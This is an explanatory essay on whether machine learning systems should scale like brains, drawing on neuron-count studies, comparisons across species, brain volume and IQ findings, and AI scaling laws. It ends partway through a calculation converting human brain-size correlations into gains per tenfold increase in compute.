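# How similar to the brain's learning algorithm a machine learning system must be before brain-like scaling should be expected

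## What is being asked, and what must a reader know first?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections. It learns by changing those connections in response to examples. Brains also consist of many units with adjustable connections. Animals with larger brains tend to be more capable, and engineers have found that larger networks, given more data and computation, tend to be more capable too. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) therefore treat the brain as a guide to what further growth in artificial networks will bring. They expect brain-like scaling, meaning gains in ability per unit of added size similar to those people infer from brains.

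The inference has three steps:

1. Brains gain ability with size in a certain way.
2. A given machine learning system resembles the brain in some respect.
3. The system should therefore gain ability with size in the same way.

A resemblance between a network and a brain is a reason to expect brain-like scaling only if it involves whatever causes brains to scale as they do. Most resemblances have no bearing on how things behave as they grow. For example, a longer ship can usually travel faster, because the wave its hull raises limits its speed and a longer hull raises a longer, faster wave. A deeply submerged submarine also has a hull and a propeller, but it raises no such wave, so the rule for ships does not apply to it. Nobody has established what causes brains to scale as they do, and the candidates range from how connections change to the data a system learns from.

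Whether to expect brain-like scaling depends heavily on which similarity to the brain matters, and two writers on AI focus on different ones. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, relies on uniformity. It argues that once engineers have a design that applies fairly uniformly to many kinds of input, as the brain seems to, larger networks are scaled-up small ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains. Steven Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, starts from the premise that the brain runs a fundamentally different type of learning algorithm from a deep neural network, and he sees no reason to expect the two to scale alike. Neither argument shows that the property it focuses on, uniformity or the type of learning algorithm, produces the scaling. Even if Byrnes is right about the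 algorithm, the two could still scale alike if something they share, such as the structure of the world they learn about, sets the rate of improvement.

The inference matters to forecasters because it lets them use differences between brains to estimate how much training computation AI systems will need. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson reasoned that if a system able to do all human tasks must be three times the size of one able to do a fifth of them, developers might cross that gap with about ten times more training computation. If present networks lack whatever makes brains scale, the comparison with brains no longer supports that estimate, and a later design that had it could advance very suddenly, as Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 1*.

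### Three claims under one name

"Brain-like scaling" can refer to a pattern across species, to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, or to differences among people.

The cross-species claim is that ability rises with the number of neurons. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers the correlation between brain size and intelligence across animals well known, but thinks it is less clear how much of it is due to neuron count.

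The comparison with chimpanzees covers a single step in brain size. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, put the chimpanzee brain at roughly one-third the size of the human brain, but they caution that volume alone may be a poor guide to what sets humans apart. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human uniqueness came from genetic increases in the overall capacity to process information and to share it among systems such as memory, attention and learning. That would fit a size-based account, although a brain might gain capacity through better wiring rather than greater volume.

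Among humans, the claim is that people with greater brain volume score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody has checked whether people with higher scores have more neurons.

These claims rest on different comparisons, so evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Species differ enormously in brain size, but they also differ in bodies, senses and ways of life. Humans and chimpanzees differ in language and culture as well as in brain size, so much of the apparent effect of a threefold enlargement might come from what people teach one another. People share the same basic brain design, so comparing them with one another is the closest to an engineer's experiment of enlarging one network. But *Scaling laws vs individual differences* notes that normal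 human brains vary less than twofold in volume, and that the curves engineers fit to artificial networks would predict very small differences in test scores over that range. A machine could therefore show a large gain from a threefold enlargement and still fail to match the pattern among people.

### Learning in one small network

The phrase "the brain's learning algorithm" covers several things that can vary separately, and a very small network is enough to distinguish them. The network has one input, two middle units and one output. The connections from the input to the middle units have strengths 0.5 and 0.2, and those from the middle units to the output have strengths 0.4 and 1.0. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, then adds up the results. (Practical networks also pass the sum through a nonlinear function, without which the middle layer would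 add nothing.) An input of 1 produces activities of 0.5 and 0.2 in the middle units, and an output of 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.6 too low.

The **architecture** is the arrangement of the units and connections before learning starts. The **objective** is the quantity that learning improves. Here, learning should reduce half the squared error, which is currently 0.18. **Credit assignment** means working out how much each of the four connections contributed to the shortfall.

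**Backpropagation**, the standard method of credit assignment in machine learning, solves this problem exactly. For a connection into the output, it multiplies the shortfall by the activity of the middle unit feeding that connection, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. For a connection out of the input, it passes the shortfall backwards by multiplying it by the strength of the next connection, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60. Each result is the rate at which the objective improves as that connection strengthens, and its negative is the error gradient.

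The **learning rule** is the procedure that changes the connections in response to experience. A simple one adds a tenth of each figure to the strength of the corresponding connection. After one such step, the output for the same input rises from 0.40 to about 0.49, and many repetitions bring it close to 1.

In backpropagation, the change to an input connection depends on the strength of another connection later in the network. A **local learning rule** uses only signals available at the connection being changed. For example, one local rule strengthens a connection in proportion to the activity at its two ends. In this network, that rule would change the two input connections in the ratio 0.5 to 0.2, while backpropagation changes them in the ratio 0.24 to 0.60, so the local rule would change the first connection more and backpropagation changes the second more. The local rule would also make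 the same changes if the right answer were 0.

Two systems can thus have the same architecture and objective but different learning rules, or share only a learning rule. "Size" can also mean different things. Engineers count parameters, which in this network are the four connection strengths. The nearest biological equivalent is the synapse, the junction between two neurons, but brain studies more often report volumes or numbers of neurons. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), mentions that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex than humans do. If so, the human brain exceeds the chimpanzee brain by a larger factor in synapses than in neurons.

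### Exponents and offsets

A neural scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a network's error to its size, its data or its training compute, which is the total amount of calculation that training consumes. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that most of these laws are power laws. For compute, the formula is

L = A × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, or error, and C is the compute. The exponent b sets how fast the loss falls with scale, and the offset A sets how good the system is at a given scale. Branwen's essay applies a published fit for language models, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with compute in petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion calculations a second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times more compute gives about 1.24. Each tenfold increase, in other words, removes only about a tenth of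 the remaining loss.

The invented figures below show what happens to a baseline system if its designers improve either the offset or the exponent.

| Compute | Baseline: 4 × C^(−0.1) | Better offset: 2 × C^(−0.1) | Better exponent: 4 × C^(−0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At every scale, the system with the better offset needs about a thousandth of the baseline's compute to reach the same loss. Forecasters express such savings as effective compute, the raw compute that an older method would need for the same result. The system with the better exponent saves nothing at the smallest scale, but its saving is a thousandfold in the middle row and roughly a millionfold in the last. At a compute of 1,000 the two improved systems have the same loss, so a researcher who tested them only at that scale could not tell which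 had the better exponent. The same problem affects any comparison between one brain and one network. A person who learns more from less experience than a machine might have a better offset, a better exponent or both, and only the exponent concerns the rate of return on further growth.

Loss also differs from ability. Branwen says he does not know what a further fall in loss would add to a model's capabilities. Brain studies rely on behavioural tasks and test scores and have no loss curve, so nobody can read an exponent for brains directly from the evidence and compare it with a network's.

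The cause of scaling curves is unsettled for machines as well. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes one theory in which a larger network approximates the pattern in its data more finely, and the scaling exponent depends on the number of independent directions in which the data vary. On that theory, two different learners trained on the same data could improve at the same rate, and similarity to the brain's learning rule would matter little. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found scaling laws in networks that learned to predict random walks on graphs, even where the data's correlations had no power-law structure. This weakens the common suggestion that the networks' power laws come from power laws already in the data, but it does not show that the learning rule is responsible.

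Some researchers reason in the other direction, from machines to brains. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) cites the success of larger artificial networks among its evidence that brain expansion in human ancestors brought large gains in cognition. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) also uses the growth of AI models to suggest that sheer expansion of circuits contributed to human intelligence. A forecaster who then cites the human brain as independent evidence about AI may be counting the same analogy twice.

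The reverse inference, from machine learning to the brain, can also suggest a limit on brain size. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) applies a relation in which training compute grows with the square of a network's size to a person with a brain twice as large as normal. That brain would need four times the computation to train. Even if it computed twice as fast, it would take twice as long to mature, and the paper suggests that evolution may not have had that option.

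### One algorithm, or a cortex that scales

An early statement of the biological side of the argument came from three researchers at Google. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, separated two ideas that are easy to run together. Their Single Algorithm Hypothesis is that one fundamental algorithm underlies all or most of what the cortex computes, with many copies running at once on different inputs. Their Scalable Cortex Hypothesis is that enlarging the architecture of our closest primate relatives, perhaps by different factors in different areas, can account for much if not all of the cognitive difference between them and humans. (The remaining hypothesis of the three concerns the division of the mind into modules.)

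Dean and colleagues base their case for a single algorithm mainly on rewiring experiments. In one, surgeons redirected visual signals in ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed an orderly map of the visual field, and the animals could perform visual tasks with it, although some visual responses were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex. This is good evidence that one region can take over another's work. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm is running, since modelling work that their paper cites found that several different learning algorithms gave similar results and none was clearly the best. Dean and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the primary sensory and motor areas. They think much less is known about the prefrontal cortex, which is disproportionately enlarged in humans and therefore matters most to the comparison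 with apes.

The case for a scalable cortex draws on how the cortex develops. Extra rounds of cell division early in its growth add columns, the small repeated groups of cells that make up its surface, and extra rounds later add neurons within each column. Dean and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of this growth is deeper circuits, which would support longer chains of inference and more deeply nested language. They compare neurons with the transistors on a computer chip. The number of transistors is a guide to performance only because engineers organise chips in a modular way that puts additional parts to use.

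A cortex that runs a single algorithm would not necessarily gain new abilities by growing. A warehouse of identical pocket calculators runs one algorithm, and adding more calculators allows more sums in an hour but no harder ones. Whether extra copies bring new abilities depends on how they connect and on whether the algorithm can use them. A cortex that ran several algorithms might also gain from growth, and Dean and colleagues expect its regular structure to bring advantages of scale even where different principles are at work. So even if a machine learning system runs the cortex's algorithm, it may not gain from size as the cortex does.

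The evidence that human brains are simply enlarged ape brains is mixed. Dean and colleagues report that humans have more or less the same cortical areas as chimpanzees and the same average number of connections per neuron, though Greenblatt has more recently disagreed about the number of connections. They also guess that a few extra rounds of cell division cannot explain every difference in the prefrontal cortex and in the areas for language and vision. In a footnote, they mention patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Each half then has only about half the usual number of cortical neurons to work with, yet the patients show no loss on standard intelligence tests. This is evidence against intelligence depending simply on the number of neurons, but it is weaker than it might seem because the two halves had usually spent years learning together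 before the operation.

Brain areas also grew by different amounts. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* (2026) cites measurements in which two areas important for language, areas 44 and 45, are 6.6 and 6.0 times larger in humans than in chimpanzees, about twice the ratio for the brain as a whole. The Scalable Cortex Hypothesis allows for different growth factors in different areas, but the unevenness matters for forecasting because an engineer who triples every part of a network is not repeating the change that separated humans from chimpanzees.

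## What happens to ability when brains get bigger across species?

The idea that humans have an enlarged primate brain was long hard to test because nobody had good neuron counts. Textbooks commonly gave the human count as 100 billion, but the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel could find no basis for that number beyond rough estimates (*In the Light of Evolution*, 2013). Biologists mostly compared brains by mass instead, and tended to assume that brains of equal mass had similar numbers of neurons. Her counts showed that this assumption is badly wrong for brains from different groups of mammals.

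### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Her laboratory's method, the isotropic fractionator, counts cells by turning brain tissue into a liquid. A technician cuts the brain into its main parts and grinds each part in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. The technician then shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stains them with a dye that binds to DNA, and counts them under a microscope in a few tiny samples of known volume. To find the proportion of neurons, the technician uses an antibody that marks NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. If one part of a brain yields 200 millilitres of liquid with 5 million nuclei per millilitre, it contained a billion cells. If 40% of the nuclei carry NeuN, 400 million of those cells were neurons.

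*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons Across but Not Within* points out that the calculation assumes the technician has collected every cell and that each cell has exactly one nucleus. A few kinds of neuron also lack NeuN. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats these as too rare to affect the totals, and notes that the method agrees with careful counts from thin slices of tissue. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla include a highly folded cortex with few neurons* reports that repeated samples from the same structure usually vary by 10% or less. These errors are small compared with the differences between species. It matters more for the question of learning algorithms that the detergent destroys every connection in the tissue, so the method cannot show how the neurons were wired.

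### Two rules for building a larger brain

Within one order of mammals, such as the rodents or the primates, brain mass M and number of neurons N follow a power law:

M = k × N^a

where k is a constant for the order. *In the Light of Evolution* puts the exponent a at about 1.5 for rodents and about 1.0 for primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 35 times heavier, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times heavier. The difference arises because rodent neurons grow larger as they become more numerous, and primate neurons mostly do not.

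Real animals show the difference over a modest range. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, whereas a doubling of brain mass in rodents brings only 60% more, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. The gap widens as brains grow. A human brain of about 1.5 kg holds some 86 billion neurons, but a rodent brain of that mass would hold only about 12 billion. To reach 86 billion, the rodent would need a brain of

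1.5 × (86 ÷ 12)^1.5 ≈ 29 kg.

Scientific American gives 45 kg. Neither figure is very reliable, because the brain of a capybara, the largest living rodent, weighs less than 100 grams, and both figures require extrapolating the rule several hundredfold beyond that. They still show that primates add neurons with much less extra brain mass than rodents do.

The human brain fits the primate rule: it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass, with the usual density in the main regions and the usual ratio of neurons to other cells. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, makes up about 82% of the human brain's mass but holds only around a fifth of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel concludes that human cognitive abilities might come simply from having so many neurons. She estimates that a chimpanzee has 28 billion neurons and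 a gorilla 33 billion.

These exponents describe only how tissue grows, unlike those of neural scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with scale. A brain could fit many neurons into little tissue and still gain little ability from each one.

The rules do explain some puzzles about brain mass. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, and a rhesus monkey and a capybara both have brains of 70 to 80 grams, yet the animals in each pair behave very differently. If the primates have many more neurons, brain mass was a poor measure of size. The few available measurements suggest that synapse density is roughly constant across species, which would give a cow about as many synapses as a chimpanzee. Synapse counts would therefore not explain the difference in their behaviour. This is a problem for comparing brains with artificial networks by matching synapses to parameters,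 because a cow and a chimpanzee would then count as models of the same size.

### Testing ability against brain size

Larger bodies have more skin to feel and more muscle to control, so part of a large brain may only run the body. Biologists traditionally corrected for this with the encephalization quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the brain mass expected for a mammal of its body size. Humans score about 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

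In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues tested how well eight measures of brain size, including the quotient, predicted cognitive ability in primates. They had already found that some primate species consistently did better than others across a broad range of tasks, and they used those results to derive a general measure of ability. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that whole-brain size and the size of the neocortex, the largest part of the cerebral cortex, both predicted ability well, but measures that corrected for body size did not.

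Deaner thought that completely controlling for body size was almost certainly a mistake, but that some correction was probably necessary. Men have larger brains than women on average without any consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than people. *A farewell to EQ* proposes a milder correction, based on primate species in which males are much larger than females. It suggests that brain mass has to rise with about the 0.27 power of body mass for ability to stay the same. An animal with twice the body mass would then need a brain about 21% larger to be equally able. Under the older correction, with a power of about three-quarters, it would need a brain 68% larger.

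MacLean and colleagues ran the broadest direct test in 2014, giving two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal learns to find food in one place, watches someone move it to another, and fails if it searches the first place. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, ahead of brain volume relative to body size.

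That result may not extend beyond monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* points out that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the A-not-B task, and that brain size did not predict scores among the other mammals (p = 0.71). Both tasks MacLean's group used measure whether an animal can hold back a habitual movement, which is a small part of what people mean by intelligence. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the data set but doubts that the data reveal how self-control evolved.

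Research on other abilities in primates mostly supports the view that absolute brain size matters. In *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found that short-term memory in 41 species was associated with total brain size but not with the encephalization quotient. Shultz and Dunbar combined 44 published analyses of primate brain evolution and found that cognition was associated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, however, brain size did not predict how well lemurs responded to where a person was looking, though the comparison covered only about half a dozen species and could easily have missed an effect.

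A correlation of this kind might also be a by-product of sensing and movement, which brains handle as well as thought. A species could have a large brain because it has sharp eyes and dexterous hands. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, using a statistical model of the possible causal paths. Brain size predicted sensory, motor and cognitive functions with nearly equal strength. They conclude that the link with cognition is not spurious, but that cognition evolved closely with sensing and movement. A larger primate brain seems to improve all three together, and nobody yet knows how much of the extra tissue goes to reasoning.

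### Elephants, whales and crows

In a 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would turn out to have more neurons than any other animal. A year later, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that an adult male African elephant had three times as many neurons as a human, though they were arranged very differently.

| | Human | African elephant |
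|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | about 1.5 kg | 4.6 kg |
| All neurons | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 16.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Cerebellum | about 69 billion | 250.7 billion |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, holds 97.5% of the elephant's neurons. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has almost 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex has more than twice as much tissue as a person's but only a third as many neurons. A chimpanzee has an estimated 28 billion neurons in its whole brain. If a fifth to a quarter of them are in the cortex, as in most mammals, its cortex has about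 as many neurons as the elephant's.

The elephant fits the view that the number of cortical neurons determines a species' level of ability. But Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum correlates best with cognition, and elephants have three times as many of these neurons as humans. Excluding the cerebellum is reasonable if it mainly serves the elephant's trunk. However, that choice was made after the neurons were counted, so the elephant is weaker independent support for the revised rule, which counts only cortical neurons.

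Pilot whales are a harder case, because they have more neurons in the neocortex than humans do. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons could argue that whales are more intelligent than tests have shown, since they have no hands and live where few experiments are possible. But other factors may also matter. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that intelligence correlates tightly only with the number of cortical neurons combined with the speed of neuronal activity, which falls as neurons sit further apart. If he is right, large brains with sparse neurons, such as those of whales and elephants, are at a disadvantage, and two brains with equal numbers of neurons can differ in ability because of their physical layout, whatever learning algorithm they run.

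Birds depart from the rule in the other direction. Crows and parrots have very small brains with densely packed neurons, and some match apes on the tests that MacLean and colleagues made popular. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports this for three members of the crow family on the cylinder task. Chappell (2016) observed in *Bird brains* that larger brains still predicted better scores among birds, but birds performed as well as primates with much larger brains. In power-law terms, birds appear to have a better offset than primates, meaning that they perform better at any given brain mass.

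However, the cylinder task may make some species look better or worse at self-control than they are. Parrots are good at waiting for a larger reward, which seems to demand more self-control than reaching around a tube, yet their poor scores on the cylinder led one group to ask in a title, *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor?* *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a songbird with a far smaller brain than a raven's performed well. We can't learn much about the gap between apes and people from a task on which a small songbird does well.

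Birds lack the layered neocortex of mammals, so that architecture cannot be necessary for ape-like performance on these tasks. Roth thinks the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. If he is right, animals with circuits arranged in the same basic way can still differ enormously in ability, and some of those differences may come from brain size.

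### From apes to humans

Herculano-Houzel and a colleague made rough estimates of neuron counts in human ancestors and their relatives by applying the primate rule to the volumes of fossil skulls. They estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its relatives, about 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. She explains the growth by diet. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, and modern people have 60 billion more neurons than an orangutan-sized ancestor, so they would need another 360 kilocalories a day. Apes on a raw diet probably cannot spend enough time feeding to get that much extra energy, and cooking may have removed the limit. This explains why brains could grow, but not how the growth affected ability.

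Critics of the claim that the human brain is a "scaled-up primate brain" object that it rests on cell counts and energy use, which would not change if the fine wiring or the learning algorithm did. A brain with a new algorithm could therefore sit exactly on the primate scaling line. The objection is sound, since the counting method begins by dissolving the wiring. It means that the measurements are not evidence that the algorithm stayed the same, though it doesn't show that the algorithm changed.

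An argument that others attribute to Jeff Hawkins, a technologist and brain theorist, tries to fill that gap. It holds that the human brain expanded too quickly for evolution to redesign its circuits. Instead, evolution copied an existing part, the cortical column, many times, as it often does with existing parts. On this view, every column runs the same procedure in monkeys, apes and people, and humans simply have more columns.

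Cortical columns are not exact copies of each other across species. If evolution had copied identical columns, each square millimetre of cortex would cover the same number of neurons in every species, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues report about 123,000 for a squirrel monkey, 80,000 for a human and 11,000 for an elephant. The columns could still run one algorithm with different numbers of cells.

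The claim about speed is also weaker than it looks, because a small genetic change can affect the whole cortex at once. Of three genes that work in humans but not in other living apes, two (ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL) increase the supply of the cells that produce cortical neurons in laboratory experiments, which is the kind of change Hawkins's argument requires. The third, SRGAP2C, makes synapses in mice mature more slowly and in greater numbers. A count of nuclei would not detect that, so the critics are right that it could miss relevant changes. But this change might be comparable to adding parameters and lengthening the training schedule in a machine learning system, and the cortex may well use the same learning rule as before.

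Childhood also grew longer. Human children depend on adults for many years while their brains develop, and *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) links larger brains across vertebrates to longer provisioning by parents. A long childhood gives a learner more experience before it has to fend for itself. Some of the difference between a chimpanzee and a person may therefore come from more training on more data, which the same algorithm could use unchanged.

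Evidence from young children makes it harder to explain differences in ability by brain size alone. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave chimpanzees and children of about two and a half a large set of problems. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Children of that age already have much larger brains than chimpanzees, so if size raised every ability together, they should have done better on the physical problems too. The comparison is imperfect because toddlers have years of development ahead and human experimenters may suit children better. Still, it suggests that children have a particular advantage in learning from others, which could come from a change in motivation or attention as easily as from additional neurons.

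### Language and culture

That advantage is central to a rival explanation, in which human achievements exceed those of chimpanzees mostly because of language and culture. A chimpanzee learns mainly from its own experience and from watching its companions. A person also receives a condensed record of what many earlier people discovered, first through speech and later through writing, so the useful experience available to one learner grows with the number of people who contribute to it. In machine learning terms, the explanation is that humans had a far better data set.

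The timing supports this account. By Herculano-Houzel's estimates, Neanderthals had roughly as many neurons as people today, but they built no cities and had no writing. Our own species lived without farming or writing for most of its history, and whole societies later acquired both within a few thousand years. Brain size cannot explain those gains because it did not increase. A band of early humans would have been visibly more capable than a troop of chimpanzees, but the gap would have been much smaller than the one between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer.

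Those who credit brain size can reasonably reply that something must have made language possible, since other apes also live in groups and have had millions of years to develop it but have not. If a larger brain allowed humans to learn language, then culture is one result of the extra size, and a still larger system might acquire abilities that people lack. Those who credit culture can answer that such a step need not repeat, because the change from almost no shared knowledge to a growing store of it happens only once. In their view, tripling the brain again would add skill without opening a comparable new source of data.

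Neither side can settle this from the human case alone, because brain size and culture grew together and probably reinforced each other. The dispute matters for machines because language models of every size already benefit from culture by training on a large part of the written record. If culture accounts for most of the step from apes to humans, tripling a model's size should improve its ability much less than that step suggests.

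### Separating size from everything else

A clean test of size would compare brains that differ in size but run the same learning algorithm on the same experience. Monkeys and apes come closest among wild animals, but larger primate brains also differ in design. The number of cortical neurons that send fibres to distant regions rises with only the 0.841 power of the total number of cortical neurons, so the share with long-distance connections is about 16% smaller in a cortex with three times as many neurons. Larger species also tend to live longer and so have more time to learn. The correlation between brain size and ability in primates therefore includes the effects of brain design and learning time.

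Breeding experiments could separate these causes better. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* stresses that almost all the evidence in this field is correlational, but researchers can breed small animals for larger brains and raise them in identical conditions. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* reports that guppies bred for larger brains had more neurons. A new learning algorithm is unlikely to evolve in a few generations, so a gain in ability in such animals would be stronger evidence that size was the cause than any comparison of species. But guppy brains are much smaller than the brains that interest forecasters.

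The best current evidence that brain size itself improves ability comes from monkeys and apes, in which larger brains go with better performance on several kinds of task and basic brain design varies least. The strength of this effect is uncertain, and longer lives and different wiring probably account for part of it. Across orders of mammals, or between mammals and birds, brain design varies so much that mass alone predicts ability poorly, and cortical neuron counts do not explain the pilot whale's ability. The step from apes to humans involved about three times as many neurons, altered synapses, a longer childhood and cumulative culture. A forecaster who attributes the whole gain in ability to the tripling in size is therefore probably using an upper limit as an estimate.

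## How much does brain size matter among humans, and how does that compare with AI scaling?

Comparing people with each other avoids most of the complications of comparing species. Researchers can also scan thousands of people and give them all the same test. They have found a small, consistent link between brain volume and test scores. One forecaster has used this link to suggest that extra computation may eventually improve AI systems faster than it has so far.

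The studies measure both brain size and IQ in standard deviations (SDs). An SD describes how widely values spread around their average. About two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average, and only about one in 44 is more than two SDs above it. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points. A correlation, written r, ranges from −1 to 1 and gives the average difference in one quantity, in SDs, that goes with a one-SD difference in the other. If r is 0.24, people whose brains are one SD larger than average have an average IQ about 0.24 SD, or 3.6 points, above 100.

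### Brain volume and test scores

The first study to measure living brains with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence in a small group of college students. Most later studies found much weaker correlations. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled the available evidence and found a correlation of 0.24 (later papers give their sample as either 6,778 or 8,036 people). *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) again pooled the evidence, this time from more than 26,000 people in 194 separate samples.

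Teams that pool the same literature can disagree because they include different studies and apply different corrections, so Pietschnig and colleagues ran their analysis under hundreds of reasonable combinations of these choices. Most gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37, and the overall estimate was again 0.24. At that value, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). Among people with the same brain volume, scores would still spread about 97% as widely as in the whole population.

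What researchers choose to publish can also bias pooled results. In the 2015 data, the correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by registering its analysis in advance. It used data from 13,608 adults over 40 in UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had two minutes to answer up to 13 reasoning questions. After controlling for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, it found a correlation of 0.19. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain went with a score 0.14 SD higher, or about 2 IQ points.

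Such a short test is noisy, and the scores of people who took it more than once correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Dividing 0.19 by the square root of 0.60 corrects for the noise and gives about 0.25, close to the pooled estimate. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, cites another analysis of 18,426 people from the same project that found 0.276. The two samples overlap, so the results are not independent, but a correlation of about 0.25 now looks secure.

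### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

Brain size and intelligence could be correlated even if a larger brain gave no benefit. Wealthier parents, for example, might give their children both better nutrition, which helps the brain grow, and better schools. Comparing siblings removes most differences of this kind, because siblings share parents and usually a home. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found one in far larger samples. The correlation within families was 0.18 for brain volume measured by MRI in 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference in another 2,698, after correction for measurement error.

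Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain size and test scores. An illness in early childhood, for example, might slow the growth of one child's brain and also damage its function. Genetic data allow a further test. If brain size affects intelligence, a genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence, but a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could act in another way. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the sites in the genome most strongly linked to brain volume had effects on intelligence in the same direction. Of 243 sites linked to intelligence, only 151 (62%) had effects on brain volume in the same direction, compared with the half or so expected by chance.

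Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but they note that the pattern weakens in larger genetic studies. They suggest that total brain volume may stand in for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain critical regions. In *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) studied 11,289 people and found the strongest link with intelligence in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain. Their genetic analysis suggested that a larger surface there raises intelligence. If a few regions produce most of the effect, the human correlation does not measure how much enlarging a whole network evenly would help.

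### Turning the correlation into a return on compute

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research converts the human correlation into a gain per tenfold increase in training compute. He takes one SD of brain size to be about 12% of volume, and assumes that it brings about 0.3 SD of IQ. Multiplying volume by ten takes about 20 successive enlargements of 12%:

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.12 ≈ 20.3 steps

20.3 × 0.3 SD ≈ 6 SD

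If compute rises in proportion to brain volume, tenfold more compute therefore brings about 6 SD of IQ.

Other assumptions give a smaller gain. If engineers increase the data in proportion to the network's size, training compute grows with the square of that size, so a brain with ten times the volume corresponds to a hundred times the compute. The gain per tenfold increase in compute then halves to 3 SD.

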